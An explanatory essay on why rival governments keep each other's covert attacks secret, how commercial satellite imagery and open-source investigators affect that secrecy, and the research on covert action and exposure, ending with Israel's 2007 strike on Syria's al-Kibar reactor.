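# Commercial satellite imagery, open-source investigators and the secrecy of covert attacks

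## Why rivals keep each other's secrets, and what outside observers can see

Collusive secrecy occurs when two adversaries both keep quiet about an act they both know of, usually without agreeing to. For example, one government bombs a site or sends its pilots to fight under another country's flag, its rival finds out, and neither tells the public. Archives show that governments did this in several wars of the twentieth century, when a few states owned nearly all the means of detecting such acts. Today companies sell satellite photographs of almost any place on Earth, bystanders film explosions on their phones, and open-source investigators (journalists, researchers and amateurs who work from material anyone can find or buy) publish what they find without asking either government. Collusive secrecy also matters to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which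 states would refrain from bidding for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. A leader can tolerate the loss of a data center more easily if only the two governments know who sabotaged it.

### Frontstage and backstage

Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gives the fullest explanation of why rivals keep each other's secrets. *Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) studies outside powers that took part covertly in other countries' wars, with long case studies of the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. It borrows its terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a theater in which people play expected roles and hide whatever would spoil the play. For Carson the play is a limited war, in which the outside powers use less than their full strength. Every audience sees the frontstage of the conflict,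 but only the governments involved see the backstage. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*, 2019), he described the adversary as a co-star with access to the backstage. The people without access are mostly each country's own public, above all the hawks who would press for retaliation.

This arrangement is odd because armies normally hide things from the enemy. Carson grants in the interview that standard theory favors exposing a rival's hidden forces, which reveals the rival's weak points, speeds up countermeasures and brings a propaganda win. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), chaired by Stacie Goddard, the political scientist John Schuessler sets out the two older explanations of wartime secrecy that Carson argues against. One is that states hide operations to gain surprise, and the other is that leaders hide wars from a public that would oppose them.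 Either could explain why the Soviet Union would conceal its own pilots, but they do little to explain why the United States would help.

Carson argues that rivals keep each other's secrets because they fear large-scale escalation, meaning a war that spreads across a region or further, or one in which major powers fight each other openly and with large forces. Silence lowers that risk in two ways.

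The first works through domestic politics. If a president announces that a rival's airmen are killing his own, the opposition and the press will demand retaliation, and if he retaliates, the rival's leader will face the same demand. While both governments keep quiet, either can respond in a small way or not at all. Carson thinks autocrats feel this pressure too, from the elites around them. Leaders also think about hawks in other countries. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of the book, highlights German records from the 1930s in which Nazi officials tracked the covert Soviet role in Spain and adjusted Germany's own role to avoid emboldening hawks in France and Britain.

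The second way is a signal between the two governments, which would work even if neither had a public to worry about. A review on the website of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, explains how. A government that intervenes covertly can't send as many troops or as wide a range of weapons, its supply lines are clumsier, and it gets no credit for standing by an ally. The rival can see these disadvantages and infer that the intervener wants to win but doesn't want a wider war. By keeping quiet, the rival gives up the diplomatic and propaganda gains of exposure, and the intervener can draw the same inference about the rival. Carson admits a drawback in the E-International Relations interview, which is that an intervener confident of the rival's silence runs less risk and so may intervene more readily.

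The Korean War is the clearest example. Soviet crews fought in every major air battle there from late 1950 to the spring of 1953, and Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American intelligence soon noticed. Memos from late 1951 and early 1952, quoted by Winter-Levy, describe a "de facto air war" between the United Nations force and the Soviet Union, with as many as 30,000 Russians involved. Schuessler cites a higher estimate from Carson's book, 40,000 to 70,000. The US government kept this secret. Paul Nitze, then head of the State Department's policy planning staff, explained in a remark reproduced on the Korean War Educator website that the public would have demanded retaliation, and the government did not want a war with the Soviets. His explanation matches Carson's first mechanism almost exactly. Rumors that the best "Chinese" and "North Korean" pilots were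 Soviet circulated for some forty years, but Soviet veterans began to confirm them only in 1989, according to *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991) in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), analyzes the episode and calls the behavior "tacit collusion".

### How good the evidence is

Carson examined 16 interventions across the four wars. By his own scoring, which Schuessler reports in Goddard's roundtable, the escalation argument is right about both outcome and process in 12 of them, meaning that the governments did what he would expect and the records suggest they did it for the reasons he gives.

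Twelve out of sixteen is a good score for a theory about secret motives, but it is not an estimate of how often rivals keep quiet, because Carson chose wars in which a larger clash was a real possibility. Dan Reiter, another of the reviewers, points out that the archives are probably thinner for recent interventions, small ones and those launched by authoritarian governments. Half a century on, nobody has a reliable count of the Soviet troops who served in Vietnam. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, complains that Carson draws his conditions so narrowly that they leave critics little to test. A harder problem, raised by Jessica Weeks, the third reviewer in the roundtable, is that leaders partly choose how much escalation they risk, and autocrats may be both more willing to take such risks and better able to keep them secret. In that case the type of government would explain some of what Carson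 attributes to fear of escalation. Carson replies that this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because leaders of regimes as different as Hitler's, Brezhnev's and Truman's all used covert intervention.

Carson acknowledges that silence can also have other causes. The Hudson Institute review adds that a government looks weak if it complains loudly and then does little, so the victim of an attack who has no good way to hit back has a reason to keep quiet whether or not it fears a wider war. Outside observers can't tell this motive from fear of escalation.

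Carson told E-International Relations that his argument covers sustained covert campaigns by outside powers in wars that could plausibly grow. He left out isolated raids and peacetime covert action, where he thinks other considerations usually drive secrecy. Read strictly, that excludes a single air strike on a reactor or a bomb in a factory, but that reading is too strict. Both mechanisms require only two governments that fear a wider war and a public that might push them into one, and Carson has extended the argument himself. In the book's *Conclusion* he applies it to Iran's covert supply of weapons to militias in Iraq during the American occupation. In his reply to the roundtable he points to episodes between Iran and the United States in the previous year, in which covert responses to provocation suggested a wish to calm things down and open ones invited more conflict. Schuessler identifies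 another limit, in conflicts where the stakes are so high that neither side can accept defeat.

### Open secrets

An open secret is a covert act that has become widely known but that the responsible government still does not acknowledge. American aid to the Afghan resistance in the 1980s was one. Winter-Levy cites the Russian presence in eastern Ukraine and American support for Syrian rebels as later examples.

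Carson argues that when a government refuses to confirm what every newspaper has reported, it still signals to its rival that it doesn't want an open confrontation. Governments may also have legal reasons for silence. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of the state practice from which customary international law develops. Reiter is only partly satisfied and asks why a refusal to admit something should matter once everyone knows about it. He thinks the answer lies in a general human habit of agreeing to ignore the obvious, which political scientists have yet to explain.

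Reiter has a point, because the domestic one of Carson's two mechanisms should be much weaker in an open secret, which hawks can read about in the newspapers. The other mechanism, the signal, remains, as does whatever room a leader gains from being able to say that nobody has confirmed anything. In the roundtable, Carson concedes that broad press coverage reduces the control that secrecy gives over escalation, but he denies that coverage removes that control. He adds that publicity can help a little, because it reassures hawks at home that their leader is doing something.

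### When somebody else can tell

Carson argues that a government is more likely to stay silent about a rival's covert act when no third party is exposing it. Of the conditions in the theory, this one matters most for anything that happens in view of a commercial satellite. Presumably, if the story is going to come out anyway, silence won't relieve pressure from hawks, and the leader who stayed silent will end up looking ignorant or weak.

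Weeks objects that an analyst can't predict whether one country will keep a secret without knowing whether the others are keeping it, and that Carson doesn't explain what decides that. This gap was tolerable while the others were mostly governments. In Korea, for example, outsiders had suspicions about the pilots but no way to confirm them.

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, give a name to what has changed since. The "disclosure decision" is the choice of whether, when and how to release sensitive information about a foreign actor. Most research on secrecy assumes that governments make it. Now a think tank with a budget for images can make it too. In 2018 President Trump declared after his summit with Kim Jong-un that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat, and within months analysts had published commercial images of thirteen hidden North Korean missile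 bases. (The article goes on to test, with survey experiments, whether such images move public opinion.)

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos discuss a case closer to Carson's in Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program*. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, all but confirmed the find on Twitter. It had probably known about the silos for a long time, and the two scholars suggest it may have stayed silent to protect its sources or to avoid domestic pressure for a harder line on Beijing. If domestic pressure played any part, a private group ended a silence that Washington had found useful, at a time Washington did not choose.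 They also allow that China may have wanted outsiders to find the silos, so the case does not prove that anyone lost a secret they were trying to keep.

Independent observers also have different incentives from a third government. A government may share the two rivals' interest in keeping a war small and can trade its silence for something, while an investigator gains attention by publishing first. There are also many investigators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty groups examine a site and each has a one in ten chance of publishing something damaging. If they act independently, the chance that all twenty stay quiet is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. In practice they are not independent, because they buy from the same few satellite companies, and a week of cloud or a company's refusal to release images can stop all of them at once. Rivals have less room for secrecy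 than they once had, but how much they have on a given day depends on conditions like these.

In Winter-Levy's view, Carson's *Secret Wars* gives only a cursory discussion of satellites, smartphones and groups like Bellingcat, the online investigators who unmasked the Russian agents sent to poison Sergei Skripal in Britain. According to the historian Matthew Hughes's review, the book argues that states will adapt, as they have before, and move towards open secrecy. States may also attempt less covert action. *Crisis of Secrecy* (De Buchet, 2025) cites work by Michael Poznansky, who found that decision-makers are well aware that phones and social media may expose them and are more cautious about authorizing covert action as a result.

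So outside observers could end collusive secrecy, or they could just turn more of it into open secrets. The outcome depends heavily on what they establish.

### Five stages of exposure

"The secret came out" can mean several different things. Five stages of exposure make it possible to compare one case with another:

1. **Noticed.** People outside the governments involved learn that something happened. A video of a flash in the night sky is enough.
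2. **Located.** They establish where it happened, to the level of a particular site or building.
3. **Shown to have done damage.** They produce evidence of physical harm, usually a pair of images from before and after.
4. **Attributed.** They establish who carried out the act.
5. **Acknowledged.** A government states publicly that it carried out the act or suffered it.

Events don't always follow this order. A government may admit to a fire at a plant before anyone has located the plant on a map, and officials may tell journalists who carried out the attack before any image shows a hole in the roof.

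The stages also differ in who controls them. Cameras and satellites work well for the first three. Attribution is much harder, because a crater looks the same whoever made it, and outsiders often depend on leaks from governments that have reasons to keep quiet. In Carson's terms, attribution is the stage that matters most, since hawks cannot demand retaliation until they know whom to retaliate against. Only governments control acknowledgement. A victim that admits to an explosion but blames a gas leak has acknowledged the damage and still kept the rival's secret. If outsiders complete the first four stages and the attacker still says nothing, the act is an open secret.

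### What the observers work with

Optical satellites take ordinary photographs from orbit. Their usefulness depends on their resolution, which is roughly the size of the smallest thing an analyst can make out, and their revisit time, which is the interval between chances for a satellite or fleet to photograph the same place. Companies tend to sacrifice some of one for the other. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* (June 2026), the American company Planet Labs operates about 200 satellites that can photograph much of the Earth every day. Most have a resolution of about three meters, enough to show a new building or a large burn mark. Vantor, formerly Maxar, has only 10 satellites, but they can resolve objects about 30 centimeters across, return to a high-priority spot 15 times a day and deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes. At that resolution,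 an analyst can tell a car from a truck and find the hole a missile left in a roof.

These are best-case figures for a customer who has ordered the pictures. An investigator who starts work a day later can use only what the company happened to photograph. Igor Morić of Princeton University calculates, in the same article, that all the commercial imaging satellites combined could cover every spot on the planet every few hours, but no single buyer can use them all. Optical cameras also need daylight and a clear sky.

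Anyone can download free images from Sentinel-2, a pair of satellites in the European Union's Copernicus program. The satellites image most land at least every five days at a resolution of 10 meters, which is too coarse to show a small crater but can show a burned-out warehouse. Investigators can use the free images to decide which sharper ones to buy.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. The satellite sends microwave pulses towards the ground and records the echoes as it moves along its orbit, and a computer combines the echoes to produce the image a much longer antenna would have captured. The sharpest commercial radar images have a resolution of about 16 centimeters, which the American company Umbra reached in 2023. Radar images are hard for a beginner to read because metal edges glare and tall structures appear to lean over, so analysts often compare two passes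 over the same place and look for surfaces that scatter the pulses differently the second time, such as a collapsed roof.

NASA publishes a free world map of fires detected by satellite heat sensors, usually within about three hours of a satellite's pass. Each sensor pixel is 375 meters across. A hot pixel over an ammunition depot on the night of a reported blast is good evidence of a fire, but not of its cause. Refineries and burning crops set off the same sensors, and a short fire between two passes does not appear on the map.

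Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System, and airliners do much the same through ADS-B. Hobbyists and companies collect the signals and put them on public maps. A crew on a secret mission can switch the transmitter off or broadcast a false position, but observers can still tell where to look when a dozen airliners suddenly turn away from the same patch of sky. Ships also need their radar, which can be detected from space. HawkEye 360, an American company, has 30 satellites that pick up such transmissions and work out where they come from, and Scientific American reports that they can return to most places about once an hour. CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* describes how Ukraine used the company's data to find Russian forces by the signals from their jamming equipment.

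Geolocation means finding where a photograph or video was taken by matching its features to maps and overhead images. An investigator with a clip of an explosion first checks that it isn't old footage with a new caption. She then lists fixed features in the frame, such as a water tower, a bend in the road or the outline of a ridge, and searches satellite maps for a place where they all line up from a single viewpoint. She can estimate the time of day from the length and direction of the shadows. If the blast is far off, she can use a second clip from another street to draw two lines of sight on the map, and the explosion lies where they cross. The overhead image she works from can be a year old, so a company that stops releasing new pictures can delay proof of damage but do little to prevent anyone from finding the site.

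All of these tools can mislead. Russia and Ukraine have both set out inflatable and wooden tanks, Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on its runways, and software can now alter or invent satellite images. Companies also decide what to release and when. During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet delayed its images of parts of the Middle East. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) notes that, around the same time, the Chinese company MizarVision was reportedly publishing enhanced pictures of American military equipment in the region.

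## What studies find about exposure and its effects

Political scientists have studied whether the risk of detection deters leaders from covert action, whether published evidence changes public opinion, and why governments confirm, deny or say nothing. None of the main studies directly tests silence between two rival governments. That would require a list of covert acts both governments knew about, including those neither ever mentioned, which are the most likely to be missing from any list. The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from American attempts to overthrow governments during the Cold War.

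### Detection and the choice to act covertly

Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, argue that covert missions are more likely to come to light in countries with dense communications networks, and that leaders tend to avoid covert action where exposure is likely. They test this on declassified American military and electoral interventions against sitting governments throughout the Cold War. They find that leaders were less likely to choose covert action over the alternatives where the chance of exposure was high. The result holds for five measures of communications networks. It also passes placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where the supposed cause should have no effect. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that Cold War-style covert operations may be a thing of the past.

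This is good evidence about what leaders choose, but it has some gaps. Countries with dense networks also tend to be richer and harder to subvert by any method, and placebo tests can only partly rule out that explanation. The sample contains only declassified operations, so if Washington still keeps some operations in well-connected countries secret, leaders will appear more restrained than they were. The study also doesn't measure how often operations were exposed.

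The result is even harder to apply to satellites. Joseph and Poznansky compare countries with many means of communication to countries with few. A commercial satellite photographs a desert as easily as a capital, so it raises the risk of exposure nearly everywhere, but only for acts that leave a mark visible from above, such as bombing a building, and not for acts like bribing a general. Other technologies threaten other methods. De Buchet considers the cover identities of intelligence officers particularly vulnerable now that software can combine scattered data about a person. Governments would probably respond by favoring methods that need nobody on the spot, such as drones or malware, which would change the kind of covert action without necessarily reducing the amount.

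A newsletter post, *Militaries of the World, China Too Can See You Coming*, argues that great powers do what they think they must "even under the glare of satellite imagery", citing China in the South China Sea, Russia in Ukraine and the United States in Iran. This conflicts with Joseph and Poznansky less than it seems to. A government that builds an airstrip on a reef expects people to see it, whereas the Cold War cases concern operations that leaders wanted to hide, where exposure defeats part of the purpose.

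### Suspicion without evidence

Joseph later worked with Matt Malis on a different question, why a president with a secret to protect would draw attention to it. In December 1960, while the CIA was secretly organizing Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, President Eisenhower publicly eliminated Cuba's sugar quota. He broke off diplomatic relations the next month, and newspapers soon began to speculate about an invasion.

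Joseph and Malis (2025), in *Cover Stories*, answer with a formal model, meaning a simplified game whose logic they work out mathematically. It has two players, a leader and an audience, which might be voters, a legislature or foreign allies. The audience accepts the leader's goal but objects to some ways of reaching it. The game has six steps:

1. Chance makes the leader either scrupulous or unscrupulous, and only she knows which. The audience starts with a belief, above 50 percent, that she is scrupulous.
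2. She learns in private whether public action, such as sanctions, would be effective, and what covert action would cost her.
3. She chooses public action, covert action, both or neither. The audience sees only the public action.
4. The policy succeeds or fails. It can succeed by luck even if she does nothing.
5. If she acted covertly, direct evidence comes out with probability λ, which Joseph and Malis call the level of transparency.
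6. The audience rewards or punishes her.

The leader's payoff is y + rβ − aₚkₚ − a꜀k꜀, where y is 1 if the policy succeeds and 0 if it fails, r is 1 if the audience rewards her, and β is the value of that reward. Acting publicly (aₚ = 1) lowers her payoff by kₚ, and acting covertly (a꜀ = 1) lowers it by k꜀. A scrupulous leader never acts covertly, because her k꜀ is greater than 1 + β, the most she could gain. The audience wants only to judge her correctly, and it punishes her once it thinks she is more likely unscrupulous than not.

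Exposure shows the audience that the leader is unscrupulous, since only an unscrupulous leader could have acted covertly. An "unexplained success", in which the leader gets the outcome she wanted without acting publicly and no evidence of covert action appears, is harder to judge because she may have been lucky or may have acted covertly without being caught.

Some invented numbers show how the audience reasons. Suppose it thinks the leader is 70 percent likely to be scrupulous. Luck alone brings success 10 percent of the time and covert action brings it 60 percent of the time. An unscrupulous leader who does nothing in public acts covertly in half of all cases. If evidence comes out 80 percent of the time, the chance that she produces an unexplained success is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.11. That is almost the same as the scrupulous leader's 0.10, so the audience's belief barely moves,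 from 70 to 68 percent. Now suppose evidence comes out only 10 percent of the time. The unscrupulous leader's figure rises to 0.32 and the audience's belief falls to 42 percent. It punishes her without a scrap of direct evidence. (In the full model she also acts covertly more often as exposure becomes less likely, which makes the audience more suspicious still.)

A leader can use a cover story to conceal a covert action. She adds a public action that she privately expects to be useless, and if the covert action works, she credits the public one. This hurts her at first, because the audience becomes more suspicious when it sees the public action and doesn't yet know the result. It helps her only later, when people ask how the outcome came about.

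Joseph and Malis show that an attacker's behavior depends on two thresholds of transparency. Above the higher threshold, the attacker never acts covertly. Between the two, she sometimes does, but without a cover story. Below the lower one, she sometimes uses covert action and a cover story together. Joseph and Malis add in a footnote that if covert action works very well and costs little, there may be no level of transparency that would deter it completely.

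The main historical case is Guatemala. In August 1953 Eisenhower authorized PBSUCCESS, a CIA operation to remove President Jacobo Arbenz, whose land reform and communist appointees had alarmed Washington. The CIA planned to train and arm 480 Guatemalans, mostly in neighboring countries, and Arbenz resigned on 27 June 1954. American officials expected to be blamed whether or not anyone found proof. Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations, warned that a strong circumstantial case "could be as effective as actual evidentiary material". He also thought "it might be a good idea to cry wolf several times before D-Day".

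Meanwhile the Eisenhower administration campaigned publicly against communism in Guatemala. It put an anticommunist resolution at the top of the agenda at a conference of the Organization of American States (OAS), and when a freighter carrying Czechoslovak weapons reached Guatemala in May 1954, Eisenhower expressed outrage and imposed a naval blockade. The CIA had been planning to plant a fake Soviet arms cache for the same purpose, but the real shipment made that unnecessary. After Arbenz fell, officials attributed the outcome to their open diplomacy, and this explanation seems to have been persuasive. Taylor, a historian of Latin America with no government ties, reviewed the affair in 1956, found little to implicate American officials in the plotting, and gave much of the credit to US diplomacy at the United Nations and the OAS.

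U.S. officials also stirred up publicity inside the United States, where it did little to frighten Arbenz and might have led reporters to the operation's secret headquarters in Florida. Joseph and Malis take this as evidence that Washington wasn't simply using every form of pressure it had. That seems right to me, but they chose Guatemala because it fitted the conditions of the model, so the case can't show how common cover stories are.

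Joseph and Malis also look for statistical evidence in data on 157 countries from 1947 to 1989, a total of 5,080 country-years. In the quarter of the sample with the least dense media, the United States threatened or imposed sanctions in 8 percent of cases where it was also intervening covertly and in 2 percent of cases where it was not. In the quarter with the densest media, the pattern reverses, to 3.5 percent with covert intervention and 8 percent without. This fits their model, in which leaders need cover stories most where evidence is scarce. But they present these as simple descriptive figures, and covert interventions are rare enough that 3.5 percent of those in one quarter of the sample may be only a handful. The model is also consistent with a positive link at low transparency but does not require one.

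The model assumes that everybody observes the outcome, and for a covert attack seen from orbit, this assumption matters more than the others. It holds when a president falls from power, but before commercial satellites it often failed when a building burned behind a fence in a closed country. Satellite images show the damage but rarely the attacker, so commercial imagery can create, in the model's terms, an unexplained success where previously the public would have known of no success at all. An attacker with an obvious motive then comes under suspicion at once, even if nobody has completed the attribution stage.

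Governments have acted on the suspicion that another state was secretly involved in a plot. In 1950 Bulgaria's communist-leaning government foiled a coup plot and expelled the American ambassador, Donald Heath, because the United States had a motive and Heath had wide connections. Seventy years later, Joseph and Malis know of no evidence that the United States was involved.

### Images and public pressure

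In Carson's theory, the public, and especially its hawks, can push two governments into a wider war. They may need very little proof first. Joseph and Malis cite experiments by Pischedda and Cheon (2023) suggesting that people demand retaliation against the alleged perpetrator of an unclaimed attack even without direct evidence of guilt. If so, two rivals gain less than they might hope from leaving attribution unproven. Somebody still has to make the allegation, but a journalist or a retired general can do that as well as a government can.

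Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos test the effect of the images themselves with survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups of people different information and compare their answers. In these experiments, commercial satellite imagery shifts opinion in a direction that depends on what it shows, and it can strengthen or weaken the effect of similar information from a government. For example, a leader who accuses a rival of an attack will find it easier to rally the public if a private company's pictures show a wrecked building, and harder if they show an intact one.

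Two scholars write in Good Authority that imagery from outside government can build pressure for or against confrontation, and can expose contradictions between a leader's claims and the facts. When images of the damage are widely published, a government will find it harder to play down an attack or exaggerate it.

These experiments are the most direct evidence available on how the public responds to commercial images, but participants answer questions just after reading about an image, without having heard rival experts argue about it for a week. A change in average opinion may also matter less to a leader than a loud reaction from a few legislators. Finally, the experiments measure opinion after publication, while the leaders Carson describes keep quiet because of the reaction they expect, which they could overestimate or underestimate.

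Public opinion can also restrain a government that acts in secret. Joseph and Malis cite Myrick (2020), who found that Americans generally disapprove of covert action by their own leader, even when the action is the same and only its secrecy differs. An attacker who fears this disapproval has a reason to stay silent that is unrelated to sparing its rival.

The discovery of Chinese missile silos in 2021 shows how private disclosure can affect a government's decision to speak. The Federation of American Scientists found a missile field after a different one had been discovered in June, and days later private analysts used similar images to identify new underground facilities at a Chinese nuclear test site. Once outsiders had published Planet's pictures, U.S. Strategic Command could confirm the silos without revealing how American intelligence had found them.

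Exposure by a third party makes silence less useful to a government, as Carson expects, but also makes speaking easier. Both effects encourage the government to acknowledge what it knows, but neither forces it to. The silos also differ from a covert attack in that nobody had died and no retaliation was due, so Strategic Command could use the news to draw attention to a rival's build-up without saying what it would do about it.

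Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos contrast this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Kennedy administration had its own spy-plane photographs of the Soviet missiles and kept the first days of the crisis secret during an election campaign. A president in the same position today couldn't count on keeping the crisis secret for that long.

### Reasons to stay silent after exposure

A government may also keep quiet about a violation to protect the rule that was broken. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicizing violations often makes other states less likely to comply, for two reasons. States that were complying learn that violations are more common than they knew. Publicity also increases the threat that a violation poses to other states, which may then feel they have to respond in kind.

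Ten countries might agree not to build a certain weapon while two of them cheat in secret. If an inspector announces the cheating, the other eight learn that the rule is weaker than they thought and that two of their neighbors may soon be better armed. Some of the eight may then start their own programs. An enforcer who foresees this has good reason to confront the cheats in private.

A government that says nothing about a rival's sabotage might be trying to prevent escalation. According to this argument, it might also stay silent when it doesn't fear a particular war, because it doesn't want the world to learn that sabotage has become normal.

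Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, study governments that stay silent about covert operations almost everybody already knows about. Officials and scholars usually define covert action by "plausible deniability", the sponsor's ability to believably deny its role. Cormac and Aldrich think this standard was largely a myth even in the Cold War. They distinguish visibility, or whether people can tell who did something, from acknowledgement. Many famous operations were open secrets. American newspapers discussed the training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, and senators toured the Afghan border in the 1980s to see the war the CIA was helping to fight.

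As early as 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. Outsiders could at most suspect Britain's role in an untraceable operation, but not prove it. A deniable operation might leave some evidence of that role, but ministers judged that they could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

Cormac and Aldrich argue that implausible deniability continues because it is useful. Carson argues that it helps both sides avoid open war, and it can also signal resolve to an adversary. President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about Britain's secret campaign against his forces in Yemen to send the people running it a Christmas card. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was sending arms to Afghanistan, because a denial would have reduced the pressure on Moscow to negotiate. Britain therefore hinted at more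 covert action than it was taking. Implausible deniability can also bring rewards at home. Kennedy was amazed when his approval rating rose to 82 percent after the Bay of Pigs fiasco.

The example closest to collusive secrecy comes from Syria in February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces. Cormac and Aldrich, drawing on Carson, argue that non-acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis. The deaths were public knowledge, so any benefit must have come from what the governments declined to say officially. However, this is a single case, and we can't know whether a Russian admission would have made the outcome worse.

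Governments can also manage an open secret through leaks. Unnamed American officials told reporters about the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen, which kept the public minimally informed and revealed that Yemen had consented. Neither government formally acknowledged the strikes or Yemen's part in them. The two governments were partners, but the method would also suit rivals, because officials can let a story circulate without confirming it on the record.

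Silence about secret operations works best when a government keeps to it consistently. Cormac and Aldrich quote Perina on the policy of neither confirming nor denying such operations. If a government denies the operations it did not carry out, its "no comment" on the others starts to sound like an admission, so it has to refuse comment on all of them. A government's refusal to comment on a mysterious explosion is therefore poor evidence of guilt, particularly if that government never comments on such things.

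Joseph and Poznansky find that leaders avoid covert action when exposure is likely. Cormac and Aldrich object that predictions of the end of covert action assume the old operations were secret, when many were not. They also complain that Joseph and Poznansky treat secrecy as all or nothing. These are fair criticisms of the prediction, but the statistical finding still needs an explanation. If exposure did leaders no harm, they would have had no reason to avoid it. The harm probably varies with the operation. A president may be happy to be known for arming a popular resistance movement, but much less happy to be known for rigging a friendly country's election.

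Cormac and Aldrich rely on well-chosen historical examples, which can show that implausible deniability is sometimes useful but not how often it goes wrong. They do list failures. In the 1960s, British special forces raided Indonesian positions to send a message, but poor communication within the Indonesian army kept it from having the intended effect. They also warn that ambiguity can get out of control. When a government hides a real operation among rumors, its rival struggles to tell which threats are serious, and over time that can raise the risk of war. During the insurgency in Iraq, one security contractor described widespread rumors that the CIA was flying in foreign suicide bombers to punish the population. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, explains the persistence of thin denials differently. He argues that covert action serves the story of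 danger that a state tells the audiences on which its power depends. On that view, an exposed operation matters mainly for whether it still fits the story.

### An age of transparency?

Larkin (2016), a US Air Force colonel, predicted in *Foreign Affairs* that journalists, campaigners and bloggers would increasingly use crowdsourced data to uncover atrocities and expose governments' hypocrisy. He also expected private security companies to trace cyberattacks to their sources and biometric systems to identify undercover agents. Several of these predictions about detection and attribution look accurate a decade later, as Bellingcat's work on the Skripal poisoning shows, but they don't imply that governments will admit more. *Transparency's Double-Edged Sword*, a summary of his argument in Defense One, also warns that constant surveillance can make tense situations less stable, which is close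 to Carson's concern about publicity.

In *Intelligence and War*, written three months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Rovner (2022) argued against scholars who had announced an open-source revolution in intelligence. In the months before the invasion, Russia gathered its forces in plain view of commercial satellites, but experts still disagreed about whether it would attack or was bluffing to win concessions. France's most senior military officer later said that his country's services had thought the conquest of Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. NATO briefings reportedly changed the minds of skeptical allies on the eve of the war. Rovner infers that those briefings contained secret intelligence about Russian plans, because the troop movements were already public.

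His evidence comes from the early stage of one war, and he admits that some of it is speculation, but his distinction is sound. A satellite image of a column of tanks can't show whether they have been ordered to cross the border. Similarly, an image of a damaged building can't show who ordered the attack or whether more will follow. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, who are more impressed by commercial imagery, concede in CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022) that states still rely overwhelmingly on covert methods to gather intelligence.

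Larkin and Rovner disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they mostly address different questions. Larkin examines whether governments can hide what they do, and Rovner examines whether governments still need to steal secrets from one another. Rovner accepts that open sources can help to trace a cyberattack afterwards, though he thinks only clandestine work can stop one in advance.

He also expects secrecy to matter when governments try to end a war. Any settlement short of total victory would require concessions, which leaders who have rallied their people against an enemy will find hard to discuss in public. Intelligence services can open a secret channel where the two sides can find out what terms might be possible before either has to defend them at home.

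## Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor

Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli jets destroyed a nearly finished nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. Israel did not admit to the strike until 2018, and the Syrian government denied that the building was a reactor. The United States, which had known about the strike in advance, kept quiet for seven and a half months. During that time, a private research group found the site in commercial satellite images.

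### A raid planned around silence

Syria had been building the reactor since about 2001 with North Korean help. In *The Silent Strike*, Makovsky (2012) draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials to reconstruct how Israel found out. In early March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, copied about three dozen photographs from the computer of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, who was in Vienna for a meeting. The photographs showed the inside of the building and a reactor that closely resembled North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert wanted to destroy the reactor before it started up, because bombing a running reactor could contaminate the Euphrates. He asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush preferred to send Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, an ultimatum, so Israel prepared to act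 alone.

Israel had fought a damaging war with Hezbollah in Lebanon the year before and did not want another with Syria. Israeli officials thought they could avoid one because Assad had kept the reactor secret. Syria was obliged to report any reactor it planned or built to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and it had not reported this one. If Israel boasted about the strike, the humiliation might force Assad to retaliate, but if it said nothing, he could pretend that little had happened, deny that the reactor had existed, and have little reason to hit back.

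The planners' term for this room to pretend was "zone of denial". Herzog (2018), who was the defense minister's chief of staff during the planning, recalls in *Israel's 2007 Strike on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* that they settled on this approach in weekly meetings of security chiefs, based partly on a profile of Assad by a team of psychologists. Assad had also stayed out of the 2006 war, which supported the same approach.

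Wertman (2022) reports in *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* that Ehud Barak, who became defense minister in June, rejected the first two plans he saw. One was discreet but might not destroy the reactor, and the other would destroy it but probably start a war. The final plan used eight aircraft, whose pilots had orders not to shoot down Syrian planes unless those planes interfered. Just before the security cabinet's last meeting, on 5 September, the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about a Syrian reactor. The military chief of staff urged the ministers to strike that night, before the story got out. Amos Yadlin, the head of military intelligence, told them that Assad would probably hold back as long as Israel stayed silent and did not embarrass him.

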